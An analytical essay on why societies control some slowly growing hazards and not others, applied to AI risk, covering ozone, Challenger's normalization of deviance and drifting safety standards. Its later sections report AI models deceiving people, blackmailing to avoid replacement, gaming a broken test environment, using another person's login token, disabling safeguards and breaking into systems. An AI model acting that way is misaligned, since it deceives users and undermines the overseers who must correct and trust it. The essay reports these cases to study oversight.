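Societies have controlled several slowly growing hazards, including some that never produced a shock. This counts against the idea that people restrain such dangers only after a shock. Chemical companies have almost stopped making the gases that destroy the ozone layer, no country still sells leaded petrol for ordinary cars, and in several rich countries the share of adults who smoke has fallen by more than half. But Canada let the cod off Newfoundland collapse, and governments have only partly limited antibiotic resistance and climate change. Social media is too recent to classify.

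| Hazard | How fast the harm grew | When the evidence was solid | Sudden event or discovery | Substitute and its cost | Who lost by regulation | Time to binding action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | Over decades | Largely by 1986; proof of what caused the ozone hole in 1988 | Ozone-hole paper, May 1985 | Cheap for spray cans; a few years of research for other uses | A few chemical companies and their customers | 13 years from hypothesis to treaty |
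| Leaded petrol | Over decades, as driving spread | 1970s | Factory deaths in 1924, with no lasting effect on policy | Other ways of refining petrol, at a few cents a gallon or less | Makers of the additive, some refiners | 50 years from first sale to US limits, 98 to the last national ban |
| Smoking (rich countries) | Over decades; cancer follows long after the first cigarette | 1950s to early 1960s | None; official reports in 1962 and 1964 drew wide attention | None needed, though quitting is hard | Tobacco companies and growers | About 15 years to the first advertising bans, over 50 to many indoor bans |
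| Newfoundland cod | Over decades, then a collapse within a few years | About 1989 | The collapse itself | No other work for many fishing towns | Fishers and fish plants | Quotas from the 1970s, but too high; closure in 1992 |
| Antibiotic resistance | Over decades | 1940s | None | New drugs, slow and expensive to develop | Farmers, drug companies, some patients | No binding global limit after 80 years |
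| Climate change | Over more than a century | About 1990 | Many disasters, none decisive | Clean energy, expensive until the 2010s | Fossil fuel producers and most energy users | Binding cuts for some countries in 1997; mostly voluntary since 2015 |
| Social media | Over 10 to 20 years | Still disputed | Leaks and individual tragedies | None that keeps the same network of friends | Platforms, advertisers, young users | About 20 years to the first national age limit |

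### From a hypothesis to the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, nonflammable, nontoxic gases. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators from the 1930s, and later in foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight frees their chlorine. Each chlorine atom can then destroy one ozone molecule after another. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

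Although nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, Americans soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in most spray cans, as Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). European governments thought the science too speculative to justify the cost, and Britain also earned foreign exchange from its CFC exports. Talks about international controls had stalled by the end of 1984.

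Twenty-eight countries adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. They agreed to share information about CFCs but did not promise to use less of them. According to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*, the convention also let the UN Environment Programme start negotiating a protocol to limit CFCs. In May 1985, British scientists reported in *Nature* that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% between 1957 and 1984.

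Formal negotiations on the Montreal Protocol began in December 1986. The United States wanted to cut CFCs by 95%, but the European Community wanted only a freeze. Under the protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, richer countries had to halve their CFC use by 1998. Developing countries got ten extra years, and later financial help. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive. The protocol entered into force in January 1989, and governments later tightened it until it required a complete phase-out. World production of ozone-depleting substances fell by 98%, from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 23,000 in 2016, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

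### How much the ozone hole mattered

By the time the paper appeared, the United States had banned most CFC sprays and governments had agreed to negotiate, so the discovery of the hole did not start the process. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, goes further, claiming that the discovery had a negligible impact on the negotiations, though he cites another work for this without setting out the evidence.

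Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gives some support to the claim. He writes that during the talks, computer models of the atmosphere made contradictory predictions, and measurements showed neither the expected ozone thinning at middle latitudes nor any of the expected harm. Scientists did not prove that CFCs were involved in the Antarctic hole until March 1988, six months after the signing, so negotiators in Montreal could not point to the hole as proof that CFCs were dangerous.

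However, people can be alarmed by something before they know its cause. In *Ozone and climate governance*, Reiner Grundmann (2018) argues that the hole focused politicians' attention because nobody had expected it. Until then, scientists had described the ozone layer as slowly wearing thin, and a hole sounded much more urgent. European leaders accused the United States of scaremongering in 1985 but accepted a 50% cut two years later. But other things had also changed in those two years. A major scientific assessment in 1986 predicted large ozone losses if CFC use kept growing, the largest American producer began to support limits, and the German Greens won more seats in parliament in January 1987.

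The ozone hole probably sped up the Montreal Protocol and made it stricter, but some agreement was likely without it. The hole's clearest effect came after the signing, once scientists had linked it to CFCs. Governments then expanded the list of controlled substances from 8 to over 90 and brought the deadlines forward.

The ozone case counts against the idea that gradual change cannot cause alarm. CFCs had built up in the atmosphere over decades, and the ozone over Antarctica had been falling for years before anyone outside a small research group knew. The discovery of this decline came as a shock. British scientists could detect it because they had kept measuring at the same place since 1957 and could compare current readings with the earliest ones. They nearly had to stop measuring in 1985. Benedick reports that the British government cut their funding that year, and that an association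 of American chemical manufacturers, which opposed controls but wanted the uncertainty settled, replaced it.

### Why the United States wanted deep cuts

Sunstein thinks the United States led the way because the treaty was an extraordinary bargain for Americans. He cites these official projections, with monetary values in 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
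|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Benefit to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent even if every other country had refused to act. That makes ozone an unusually easy problem, because the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each country does better by letting the others bear the cost, whatever they decide. But acting alone would have secured only 38% of the benefit, mostly by delaying the damage. By 2100, growing production elsewhere would have destroyed almost as much ozone as if the United States had done nothing.

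Grundmann disputes that such calculations decided the matter. In *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), he argues that the treaty came about despite the Reagan administration's long resistance, and that American producers wanted their European competitors to face the same restrictions. The order of events partly supports him. Militello describes an American negotiating position from November 1986 that already aimed to eventually eliminate the most dangerous chemicals. The White House economists' study came in May 1987, too late to have produced that position.

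A cost-benefit analysis may have saved the Montreal Protocol. Records in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that in early 1987 several departments, led by Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, tried to reopen the scientific questions and block deeper cuts in CFCs. Economists who had been skeptical of regulation then found that the benefits of a freeze followed by a 20% cut exceeded the costs by about 100 to 1. On 18 June, after meeting both sides, Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he approved every option that the State Department and the EPA supported, though nobody knows exactly what persuaded him.

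### Where the substitutes came from

Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, and CFCs were a small and not especially profitable part of their business. Grundmann adds that cheap substitutes became available. On this account, the treaty succeeded mainly because few companies had to change and they could do so cheaply.

The account is right about the outcome, but nobody could be sure of that outcome in 1987. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) shows that many of the substitutes appeared because companies expected regulation. DuPont, the largest producer, spent about $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s, when restrictions seemed likely. It revived this research in 1986, the year it endorsed international limits, and spent over $45 million in 1989 alone. In 1988 the industry did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a, a leading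 replacement for the CFCs in refrigerators, before 1993. A year later, with a treaty in force and competitors close behind, DuPont planned to start commercial production by the end of 1990.

American officials had counted on this. Militello reports that they thought manufacturers would resume their research only if they expected CFC production to fall steeply. The prospect of regulation therefore lowered the cost of a substitute, which in turn made regulation easier. The companies' substitutes, HFCs, spare the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to amend the protocol to phase them down too.

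The treaty's treatment of different chemicals is the best evidence that public alarm was not enough. The public had heard about the same ozone hole, yet governments acted much more slowly on methyl bromide than on CFCs. American farmers used methyl bromide to sterilize soil, especially for strawberries, and lobbied for exemptions wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption". That phrase was so vague that the exemptions delayed the phase-out by years, although replacing the gas turned out to be fairly easy. Nitrous oxide, which comes mostly from agriculture and also destroys ozone, is still outside the treaty. The chemicals differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that organized users can delay action even when the public is worried.

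### Leaded petrol and smoking

Leaded petrol did produce an early shock. Oil companies began selling it in 1923, after engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. The next year, five workers who made the additive at a New Jersey refinery died after hallucinating and becoming violent. Newspapers covered the deaths heavily, New York City banned the fuel, and its makers suspended sales. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General then found no good grounds for prohibiting it, and sales resumed in 1926. The committee looked mainly at whether drivers and garage workers fell ill within months, and could not measure slow harm to the whole population.

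Lasting limits came almost fifty years later, with no comparable event before them. The United States wanted to reduce smog, which required catalytic converters, and lead ruins them. New cars therefore needed unleaded petrol regardless of any concern about lead poisoning. The EPA also began limiting lead to protect health in 1973, and evidence that small amounts lowered children's intelligence grew stronger over the decade. The average American's blood lead level fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

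Smoking declined without a shock or a good substitute. Researchers in Britain and the United States linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1950, and official reports in both countries endorsed the link in 1962 and 1964. The tobacco companies disputed it for decades. Governments introduced a long series of modest measures, including health warnings, advertising bans, higher taxes and, once researchers had shown that secondhand smoke is harmful, bans on smoking indoors. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, compared with roughly 11% in the early 2020s.

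These two cases show that societies can control a slow hazard without a sudden shock, so the argument's third step is too strong if it covers all hazards. But its claim about AI is narrower, that developers and governments will hold back *together* only after alarm. A country that bans leaded petrol protects its own children even if its neighbors keep using it, and a country that reduces smoking doesn't fall behind its rivals. Only the ozone treaty tests whether rivals can coordinate, and even in that case the largest player could gain by acting alone.

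Millions of people also died while governments took their time over tobacco. Calling smoking a success means only that the policies eventually worked.

### Cod, antibiotics and the climate

A single government with clear authority can still fail to control a slow hazard, as Canada did with Newfoundland's northern cod. The catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, when foreign trawlers took most of it. In 1977 Canada extended its control to 200 nautical miles from shore, which covered most of the stock, and set quotas that it believed would let the fish recover. Its scientists estimated the stock partly from trawlers' hourly catch, which stayed high because the remaining cod gathered in dense groups that trawlers could find. Small-boat fishers near the coast, whose catches were falling, complained during the 1980s that the official estimates were wrong.

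By 1989 the scientists agreed, and advised the government to allow a catch of only 125,000 tonnes. The government allowed 235,000, because a deeper cut would have put thousands of people out of work. It took drastic action only when the stock had fallen to a tiny fraction of its former size, closing the fishery in July 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs anyway. When Canada ended the moratorium in 2024, it set a quota of 18,000 tonnes, about 2% of the 1968 catch. Whether rules that set catches automatically would have done better is part of the larger question of fixed thresholds.

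Antibiotic resistance has never had a comparable moment. Bacteria that survive a drug multiply, so every course of antibiotics slightly increases the chance that the drug will fail someone else. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about this in 1945. By the most detailed global estimates, resistant infections directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and are forecast to cause 1.91 million a year by 2050. In 2025 the World Health Organization reported that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide were resistant to antibiotics. The European Union banned the use of antibiotics to fatten livestock in 2006, and its farmers have since sharply cut their antibiotic use. At the United Nations in 2024, governments set a goal of 10% fewer deaths associated with resistance by 2030, but the declaration is not binding.

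Antibiotic resistance lacks nearly all the conditions that helped bring CFCs under control. Doctors, patients and farmers in every country contribute to it, and each benefits immediately from using antibiotics. A new antibiotic earns its developer little because doctors are supposed to hold it in reserve. The deaths are also easy to miss, since a death certificate may list only pneumonia or the operation that led to an infection.

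Climate change has had many alarming events, but Grundmann points out that none was unexpected in the way the ozone hole was, and people soon stop remarking on unusual warmth. The larger difference is economic, because transport, farming, heating and industry all depend on fossil fuels, and an agreement among a few companies would not settle the matter. American officials expected the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding targets for richer countries, to cost the United States more than it gained, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target.

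Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025, when the world was about 1.4 °C warmer than in the late nineteenth century. The UN Environment Programme estimated that year that current policies would lead to 2.8 °C of warming by 2100. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the projection was 3 to 3.5 °C. Part of this improvement came from cheaper substitutes for fossil fuels, such as solar electricity, whose cost has fallen by roughly 90% since 2010. Climate policy began to work better as clean energy became cheaper, which the ozone case would lead us to expect.

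When Sunstein's article appeared again in 2008, Daniel Magraw objected that its comparison played down the differences between the two problems and relied too heavily on cost-benefit analysis. Estimates of costs and benefits decades ahead can indeed vary enormously with the assumptions, but they still help to explain why governments acted, because officials at the time believed them.

### Social media as a recent case

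Billions of people used social media before governments seriously tried to limit its effects on users. Australia became the first country to enforce a minimum age of 16 on the main platforms in December 2025, about two decades after Facebook began. Unlike with cigarettes, researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. One study of adolescents found that using it was associated with feeling better for some, feeling worse for others, and little difference for the rest.

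In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) think AI could repeat this history. They coin the term "trajectory neglect" for the way safety assessors underestimate harms that build up over long use by concentrating on vivid catastrophes, single incidents or individual outputs. Every post in a person's feed may be acceptable while the feed shows them an ever narrower range of opinion. Similarly, a chatbot may give a lonely user a hundred reasonable replies that together make them trust their friends less.

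They give three reasons why such harm escapes notice. It leaves no single event to investigate. It is hard to attribute, since someone may become isolated because they use a chatbot or use a chatbot because they are isolated. And it is hard to measure without deciding what to compare the person with. A four-week chatbot experiment they discuss illustrates the difficulty of attribution. The types of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this doesn't show that the extra use harmed them.

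Li and colleagues use social media as a guide to what researchers should look for, without claiming that AI has the same effects. Their examples concern harm to users' judgment and privacy, so a society could address all of them and still be unprepared for an AI system that escapes human control. Social media is nevertheless a discouraging political precedent, because it became part of daily life before the evidence about its effects was clear, and by then any strict rule would have taken something away from most of the population.

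### What separates the two groups

A sudden shock, a cheap substitute or a small number of producers might explain why societies controlled some of these hazards and not others. Leaving out social media, the six cases sort roughly as follows.

| Hazard | Shock before effective action was due | Cheap substitute | Few producers | Largely controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
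| Leaded petrol | No, at the time of the lasting limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smoking | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Newfoundland cod | No, until the collapse | No | No | No |
| Antibiotic resistance | No | No | No | No |
| Climate change | Yes, repeatedly | Not until recently | No | No |

The number of producers matches the outcome in all six cases, while the availability of a cheap substitute matches it in five and the occurrence of a shock in three. A regulator can inspect a few factories much more easily than millions of farms, and a few companies can agree to change together. But a small industry can also organize well against regulation, as the tobacco companies did, so having few producers does not guarantee success.

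Six cases cannot settle this. A feature that has no influence on the outcome, and is equally likely to be present or absent in each case, would still match all six outcomes one time in 64. Somebody who tried ten such features would have about a 15% chance of finding at least one perfect match. The classifications are also debatable, and anyone making them already knows the outcomes. If climate disasters do not count as shocks, for example, the shock explanation matches four cases instead of three. The features also tend to occur together, so only one case, smoking, shows how well a society manages a hazard with few producers and no cheap substitute, and smoking took half a century to bring under control.

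Within the ozone case, the comparison between CFCs and methyl bromide is more persuasive, because much of the public alarm was the same for both. It suggests that a shock helps most when the affected companies can afford to accept restrictions.

### Which features AI shares with each group

A few companies make the most capable AI models, using advanced chips from even fewer manufacturers. AI resembles CFCs in this respect, and governments would not have to monitor every user to slow development at the frontier. The resemblance weakens as older capabilities become cheap and companies publish models that anyone can download and run. The number of producers would then grow, as it would have with CFCs if poorer countries had built their own plants.

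In most other respects AI looks more like fossil fuels or antibiotics. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a large chemical company, but a company that exists to build advanced AI has little else to sell. Users in nearly every industry benefit at once, while the worst risks are uncertain and fall on everyone. There is also no obvious substitute for a more capable general-purpose model. Narrower systems might provide much of the economic benefit with less danger, and companies might develop safer designs faster if they expected rules to require them, as chemical companies did with CFC replacements. But nobody has shown that narrower systems or safer designs would be cheap.

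It is also unclear whether a country would gain by restraining AI alone. If the main danger comes from its own companies' systems, it might benefit, as the United States would have from cutting CFCs alone. If rivals soon build equally dangerous systems, restraint may only delay the harm, and the country may also fall behind. Governments that expect the second outcome will want assurance that others are holding back too. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions offer one model. Countries that together controlled the supply of advanced chips could similarly refuse to sell them to anyone outside an agreement.

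Lead was removed from petrol partly because it damaged catalytic converters, which governments and carmakers needed to cut other pollution. Rules on reliability and security might similarly restrain some dangerous AI systems without agreement about catastrophic risk, because companies already want agents that follow instructions and do not leak data or damage systems. This would help only if the features that make a system dangerous also make it a poor product.

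The largest difference between ozone and AI is time. The ozone negotiators had 13 years between the hypothesis and the treaty. They could start with a 50% cut because they expected to strengthen it before the worst damage occurred. At the recent rate, the length of task that AI can complete would double more than twice in nine months, which is how long the formal ozone talks lasted. A modest first agreement on AI could still be valuable, but its members might have to revise it within months.

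## How developers' own standards shift step by step

AI companies see their models misbehave before governments and the public do. If a company's safety standards stayed fixed while its models became more dangerous, the models would eventually breach those standards, and the company would have a reason to stop even if nobody outside it was alarmed. But standards can also shift through normalization of deviance, in which staff accept departures from their own safety rules because earlier departures did no harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan popularized the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book about why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

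### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. Neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected the gas to touch the rings, according to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident.

A 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In January 1979 he drafted a memo, which his branch chief signed, objecting that the second ring could lose contact with the metal. The commission found no reply. In 1980 NASA classified the joint as having a working backup, even though, according to the same document, nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once pressure passed about 40% of its maximum.

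On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. Managers did not mention this at the top-level review before the next flight. Thiokol blamed holes in the putty that protected the rings and began testing other ways to apply it. In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the second ring was not a reliable backup and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA then granted the waiver that its rules required to fly with such a part.

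Damage to the O-rings became common in 1984 and 1985. After a very cold launch in January 1985, engineers found soot beyond a primary ring. On a flight that April, gas got past the primary ring in a different joint and eroded the secondary ring. In July, NASA imposed a launch constraint that should have stopped flights until engineers solved the problem, but it waived the constraint flight after flight. The evening before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers advised waiting for warmer weather because cold rubber might not seal. NASA managers disputed their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

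The same sequence could occur in any organization that tests a risky technology by using it.

1. Something happens that the safety standard does not allow.
2. Engineers study it, find a plausible explanation and conclude that the system can tolerate it.
3. Managers record it as an acceptable risk.
4. The next use ends safely, which seems to confirm their decision.
5. When something worse happens, engineers compare it with the revised standard instead of the original one.

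Let S be the most damage an organization will accept, and x the damage on its latest flight. If the flight returns safely, the new standard is

S′ = max(S, x).

The amount of damage a developer accepts can rise but never fall, and it soon equals the worst damage the developer has survived. The developer cannot tell from this how much more damage would be fatal.

The O-rings fit this formula only loosely. In the type of joint that destroyed Challenger, the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring occurred in 1981, so the damage did not get deeper with each flight. Instead, it became more frequent and reached the backup ring. An AI company could likewise see the same kind of misbehavior more often, or in more important settings, without any single case looking worse than the last.

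Before Challenger's final launch, space shuttles had flown 24 times without a disaster. If every flight had carried the same risk, 24 safe returns would have ruled out only risks above about 12% per flight, at the usual 95% confidence level. The record was even weaker evidence about launching in freezing weather, which no shuttle had done.

### Whether anyone knew better

Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that NASA's engineers and managers sincerely believed the shuttle was safe. The evidence reached them in a misleading order. After a flight with O-ring damage, the next often had little or none, which suggested that they had fixed the problem. Some damage occurred in such unusual conditions that they did not expect it again. Once erosion became frequent, they took it as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted. NASA did halt flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct,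 but its budget and schedule left little room to stop for problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

Reviewers did not catch the mistake either, because they relied on the project engineers for information. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning an organization's structure hides how serious a problem is even when nobody conceals anything. New employees who questioned the practice learned that it was how things were done, much as young fishers learn to see depleted seas as normal.

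The commission blamed the managers more. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, it concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next. Vaughan rejects the comparison. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that engineering analysis and later successes had convinced people it was safe to fly.

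Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds most of Vaughan's account persuasive but thinks she goes too far in ruling out misconduct. Showing that people followed the rules does not show that they believed what they signed. Vaughan also had limited access to events at Thiokol, where the engineers may have been more worried than her account suggests. They recommended against the launch even though they lacked hard data, which was very unusual, and their managers then left them out of the final decision. Six months before the accident, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had also warned in a memo that the joint could cause a catastrophe and cost lives.

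Probably some people's standards shifted while others' did not, and those who still objected lacked the authority to stop a launch. AI companies need a different remedy for each problem. Staff who have sincerely come to accept a danger need an outside standard to compare it with, and those who still see the danger need the power to delay a release.

The Challenger disaster changed NASA only temporarily. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had been coming off for years, and NASA had come to accept the foam loss much as it had accepted O-ring erosion. Vaughan notes that NASA added safety staff after Challenger but cut them again as budgets tightened and safe flights accumulated.

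### How the frequency of a problem changes what people count as one

NASA changed its standard through formal decisions, but standards can also shift without anyone deciding to change them. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed Harvard students hundreds of dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier judged not blue. Students who saw a constant share did not change their judgments.

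| Study | Students analyzed | What they judged | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Blue dots | The basic experiment |
| 2 | 39 | Blue dots | A warning that blue dots would become rarer |
| 3 | 91 | Blue dots | Instructions to be consistent, with a $10 prize for the five most consistent students |
| 4 | 37 | Blue dots | A sudden fall from 50% to 6% for some students |
| 5 | 22 | Blue dots | A rise from 6% to 50% |
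| 6 | 48 | Threatening faces | A social judgment |
| 7 | 84 | Unethical research proposals | A moral judgment, with the unethical share falling from 33% to 4% |

The concept expanded in every study where its instances became rarer. Warnings, instructions and money did not prevent this, and the sudden fall in study 4 had about the same effect as the gradual one. In study 7, students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching after telling them it relieves itching.

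The fifth study is the most relevant to AI incidents, which have become more common. When blue dots became more frequent, students stopped calling some of the intermediate ones blue. By analogy, a safety team that sees more and more deception might stop recording mild cases as deception, and its count would then understate the increase. In the extreme case, a team that always investigated the worst 1% of transcripts would find the same number of problems per million transcripts however badly the models behaved. If developers made serious misbehavior rarer, the team might instead start reporting trivial cases and fail to notice the improvement.

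However, the evidence about what happens when frequency rises is limited. Study 5 had 22 participants, and Levari and colleagues did not test a rise with faces or research proposals.

Feedback can also reverse the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people who learned after each judgment whether they had been right tended to miss rare targets instead of seeing too many. Without feedback, Levari's pattern appeared in simple classification tasks but was weak or absent in several more realistic ones. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, it was too weak to be statistically reliable among volunteers judging skin lesions. In *Hip fracture or not*, novices followed Levari's pattern, while experts did the opposite.

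AI safety staff are experts, but they seldom find out for certain whether a suspicious transcript showed a model scheming, so it is unclear which result applies to them. Mixing in transcripts with known answers and telling reviewers how they did might keep their judgments steadier. Handing the work to software would not necessarily solve the problem. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, trained a very small neural network on a category that became rare, and it then recognized only 61% of that category's members. The large models that companies use to screen transcripts may behave quite differently.

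### The moving definition of intelligence

People have long revised what counts as intelligence in a similar way. The computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is whatever machines have not done yet, which became a standing joke in the field. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

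People seem to use the word "intelligent" more narrowly as machines succeed at more tasks, much as participants in Levari's fifth study came to use the word "blue" more narrowly. Hofstadter, though, had good reason to change his mind about chess, because Deep Blue played it well while being able to do little else. A developer can similarly decide that a test was too easy each time a model passes one meant to reveal a dangerous ability, and sometimes the developer will be right. But if the developer replaced the test every time, no result could ever count as a reason to stop.

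### Why many small steps may escape scrutiny

*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* considers slow takeoff safer on the whole, but it also argues that if AI capabilities rise slowly, researchers may take each step without carefully evaluating its risks, because no release is obviously the dangerous one. By contrast, physicists calculated whether the first atomic bomb test could ignite the atmosphere, and they examined whether CERN's largest particle collider could create something that would destroy the Earth before it was started. Both projects had a definite moment when the danger would begin, so people knew what to analyze and when.

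The two physics cases are weaker precedents than they seem. Both analyses were reassuring, so nobody knows whether either project would have stopped if the answer had been less definite.

Small risks add up over many releases. If a company releases 20 models and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The 1% risk might pass as ordinary uncertainty at each release, even though a scientist who proposed a single experiment with an 18% chance of catastrophe would face intense scrutiny.

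The argument does not account for the safety reports that AI developers publish release by release. These reports, called system cards, describe a new model's abilities, the tests it went through and the problems its developer found. The cards for major models now often exceed a hundred pages, so developers do analyze large steps, but smaller ones sometimes escape analysis. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

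Reviewers who report on every release can also miss a gradual rise in risk if they mainly compare each model with its predecessor. If they approve any model that is no more than 10% riskier than the one before, the risk could be 6.7 times its starting level after 20 releases, even though each model passed. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy partly addressed this by requiring a new full assessment once enough improvements had accumulated since the last assessment, even if no single model was a large advance.

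### When scheming becomes ordinary

Marius Hobbhahn's *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) imagines how developers might keep releasing models they know are flawed. Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The essay describes what he considers the most typical route to catastrophe, not what he expects to happen overall.

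In this scenario, AI agents regularly deceive their users and try to switch off safeguards that get in their way. Developers catch most of these attempts, and the ones they miss do limited damage, though people sometimes die. When asked why they still use these agents, developers answer that the agents "are also really good at coding". The safeguards always seem good enough to release the next model. Then, within six months to three years, AI goes from transforming the economy to far exceeding human ability, and the safeguards are no longer enough.

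The developers in Hobbhahn's scenario need not be making NASA's mistake. He grants that the early systems do more good than harm, so continuing to use them may be reasonable. People tolerate more harm because the benefits have grown, even if nobody has changed how they weigh the two. The danger comes from later systems, and the acceptable record so far is little evidence that those will be safe. The companies and governments in his scenario know that the situation is dangerous, but each fears that a rival will win if it stops, so alarming them further would not be enough to make them stop.

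A reader of the essay objected that it assumes there will be no warning shot. Hobbhahn replied that even events that would seem like warning shots today, such as severe loss of life, would by then look small compared with the benefits of AI. The reader still thought that a single incident in which misaligned AI killed dozens of people would be enough to alarm the public.

### How descriptions of misbehavior have changed

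System cards contain some evidence that behavior which once caused a stir is now reported routinely. GPT-4's card in 2023 described how the model, during a test, told a TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment so that he would solve a CAPTCHA for it, and that one lie made headlines. GPT-5's card in August 2025 reported deception as a rate, with OpenAI's monitor flagging 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses as deceptive, compared with 4.8% for the earlier o3.

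Models' awareness of being tested followed a similar path. In March 2024, an Anthropic employee posted that Claude 3 Opus had remarked that a question looked like a test, and the post spread widely online. Eighteen months later, the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model had said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit.

Developers' wording may have softened too. When o1-preview got around a broken test environment in 2024, OpenAI called the behavior benign but added that it showed key elements of power seeking. When Claude Opus 4.6 used another person's login token without permission, Anthropic's February 2026 system card described the incident under the heading of overly agentic behavior. The incidents and companies differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

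Reporting misbehavior as a rate does not prove that a company has come to accept it. GPT-5's rate was lower than its predecessor's, and developers who measure misbehavior regularly are paying more attention to it than they did in 2023. Anthropic also investigated how suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested affected its behavior, and found that the model misbehaved somewhat more. NASA had a standard that clearly ruled out eroded O-rings, whereas AI companies have mostly never stated how much deception would block a release, so it is hard to show that they have departed from a standard.

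Developers have sometimes become stricter. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively, then said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. A month later Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of a fictional scenario in which engineers planned to replace it. Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed so often, and Anthropic changed the model's training before release. Later Claude models almost never resorted to blackmail in such tests, although some may have recognized the scenario. In 2026 both companies paused some work after their agents broke into other organizations' systems.

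These examples come from a few well-known cases, so they cannot establish which way standards have moved overall. For a better test, researchers could collect every system card description of a fixed list of behaviors, remove the names and dates, and ask reviewers how serious each incident sounds. The reviewers would read the descriptions in random order so that their own standards did not drift with those in the cards. If later descriptions of equally harmful acts sounded milder, that would be evidence of normalization.

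## Public and political alarm about AI from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the next four years, AI improved quickly but mostly incrementally, and pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about it. This period is therefore the most direct test of whether people stay calm when AI progress is gradual.

If people become habituated to AI progress, their concern should stay flat or fall as the systems become more capable, and each incident should cause less reaction than a similar earlier one. Some writers on AI risk instead expect concern to grow without any single shock. They think AI will visibly change work, schools and politics over several years, and that people will take their opinions from those around them, as they usually do. A slow takeoff would leave more time for this than a fast one.

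Concern alone may not change much. People can worry about AI without ranking it among the country's main problems, and can support rules that their government never passes.

### Newspaper coverage before ChatGPT

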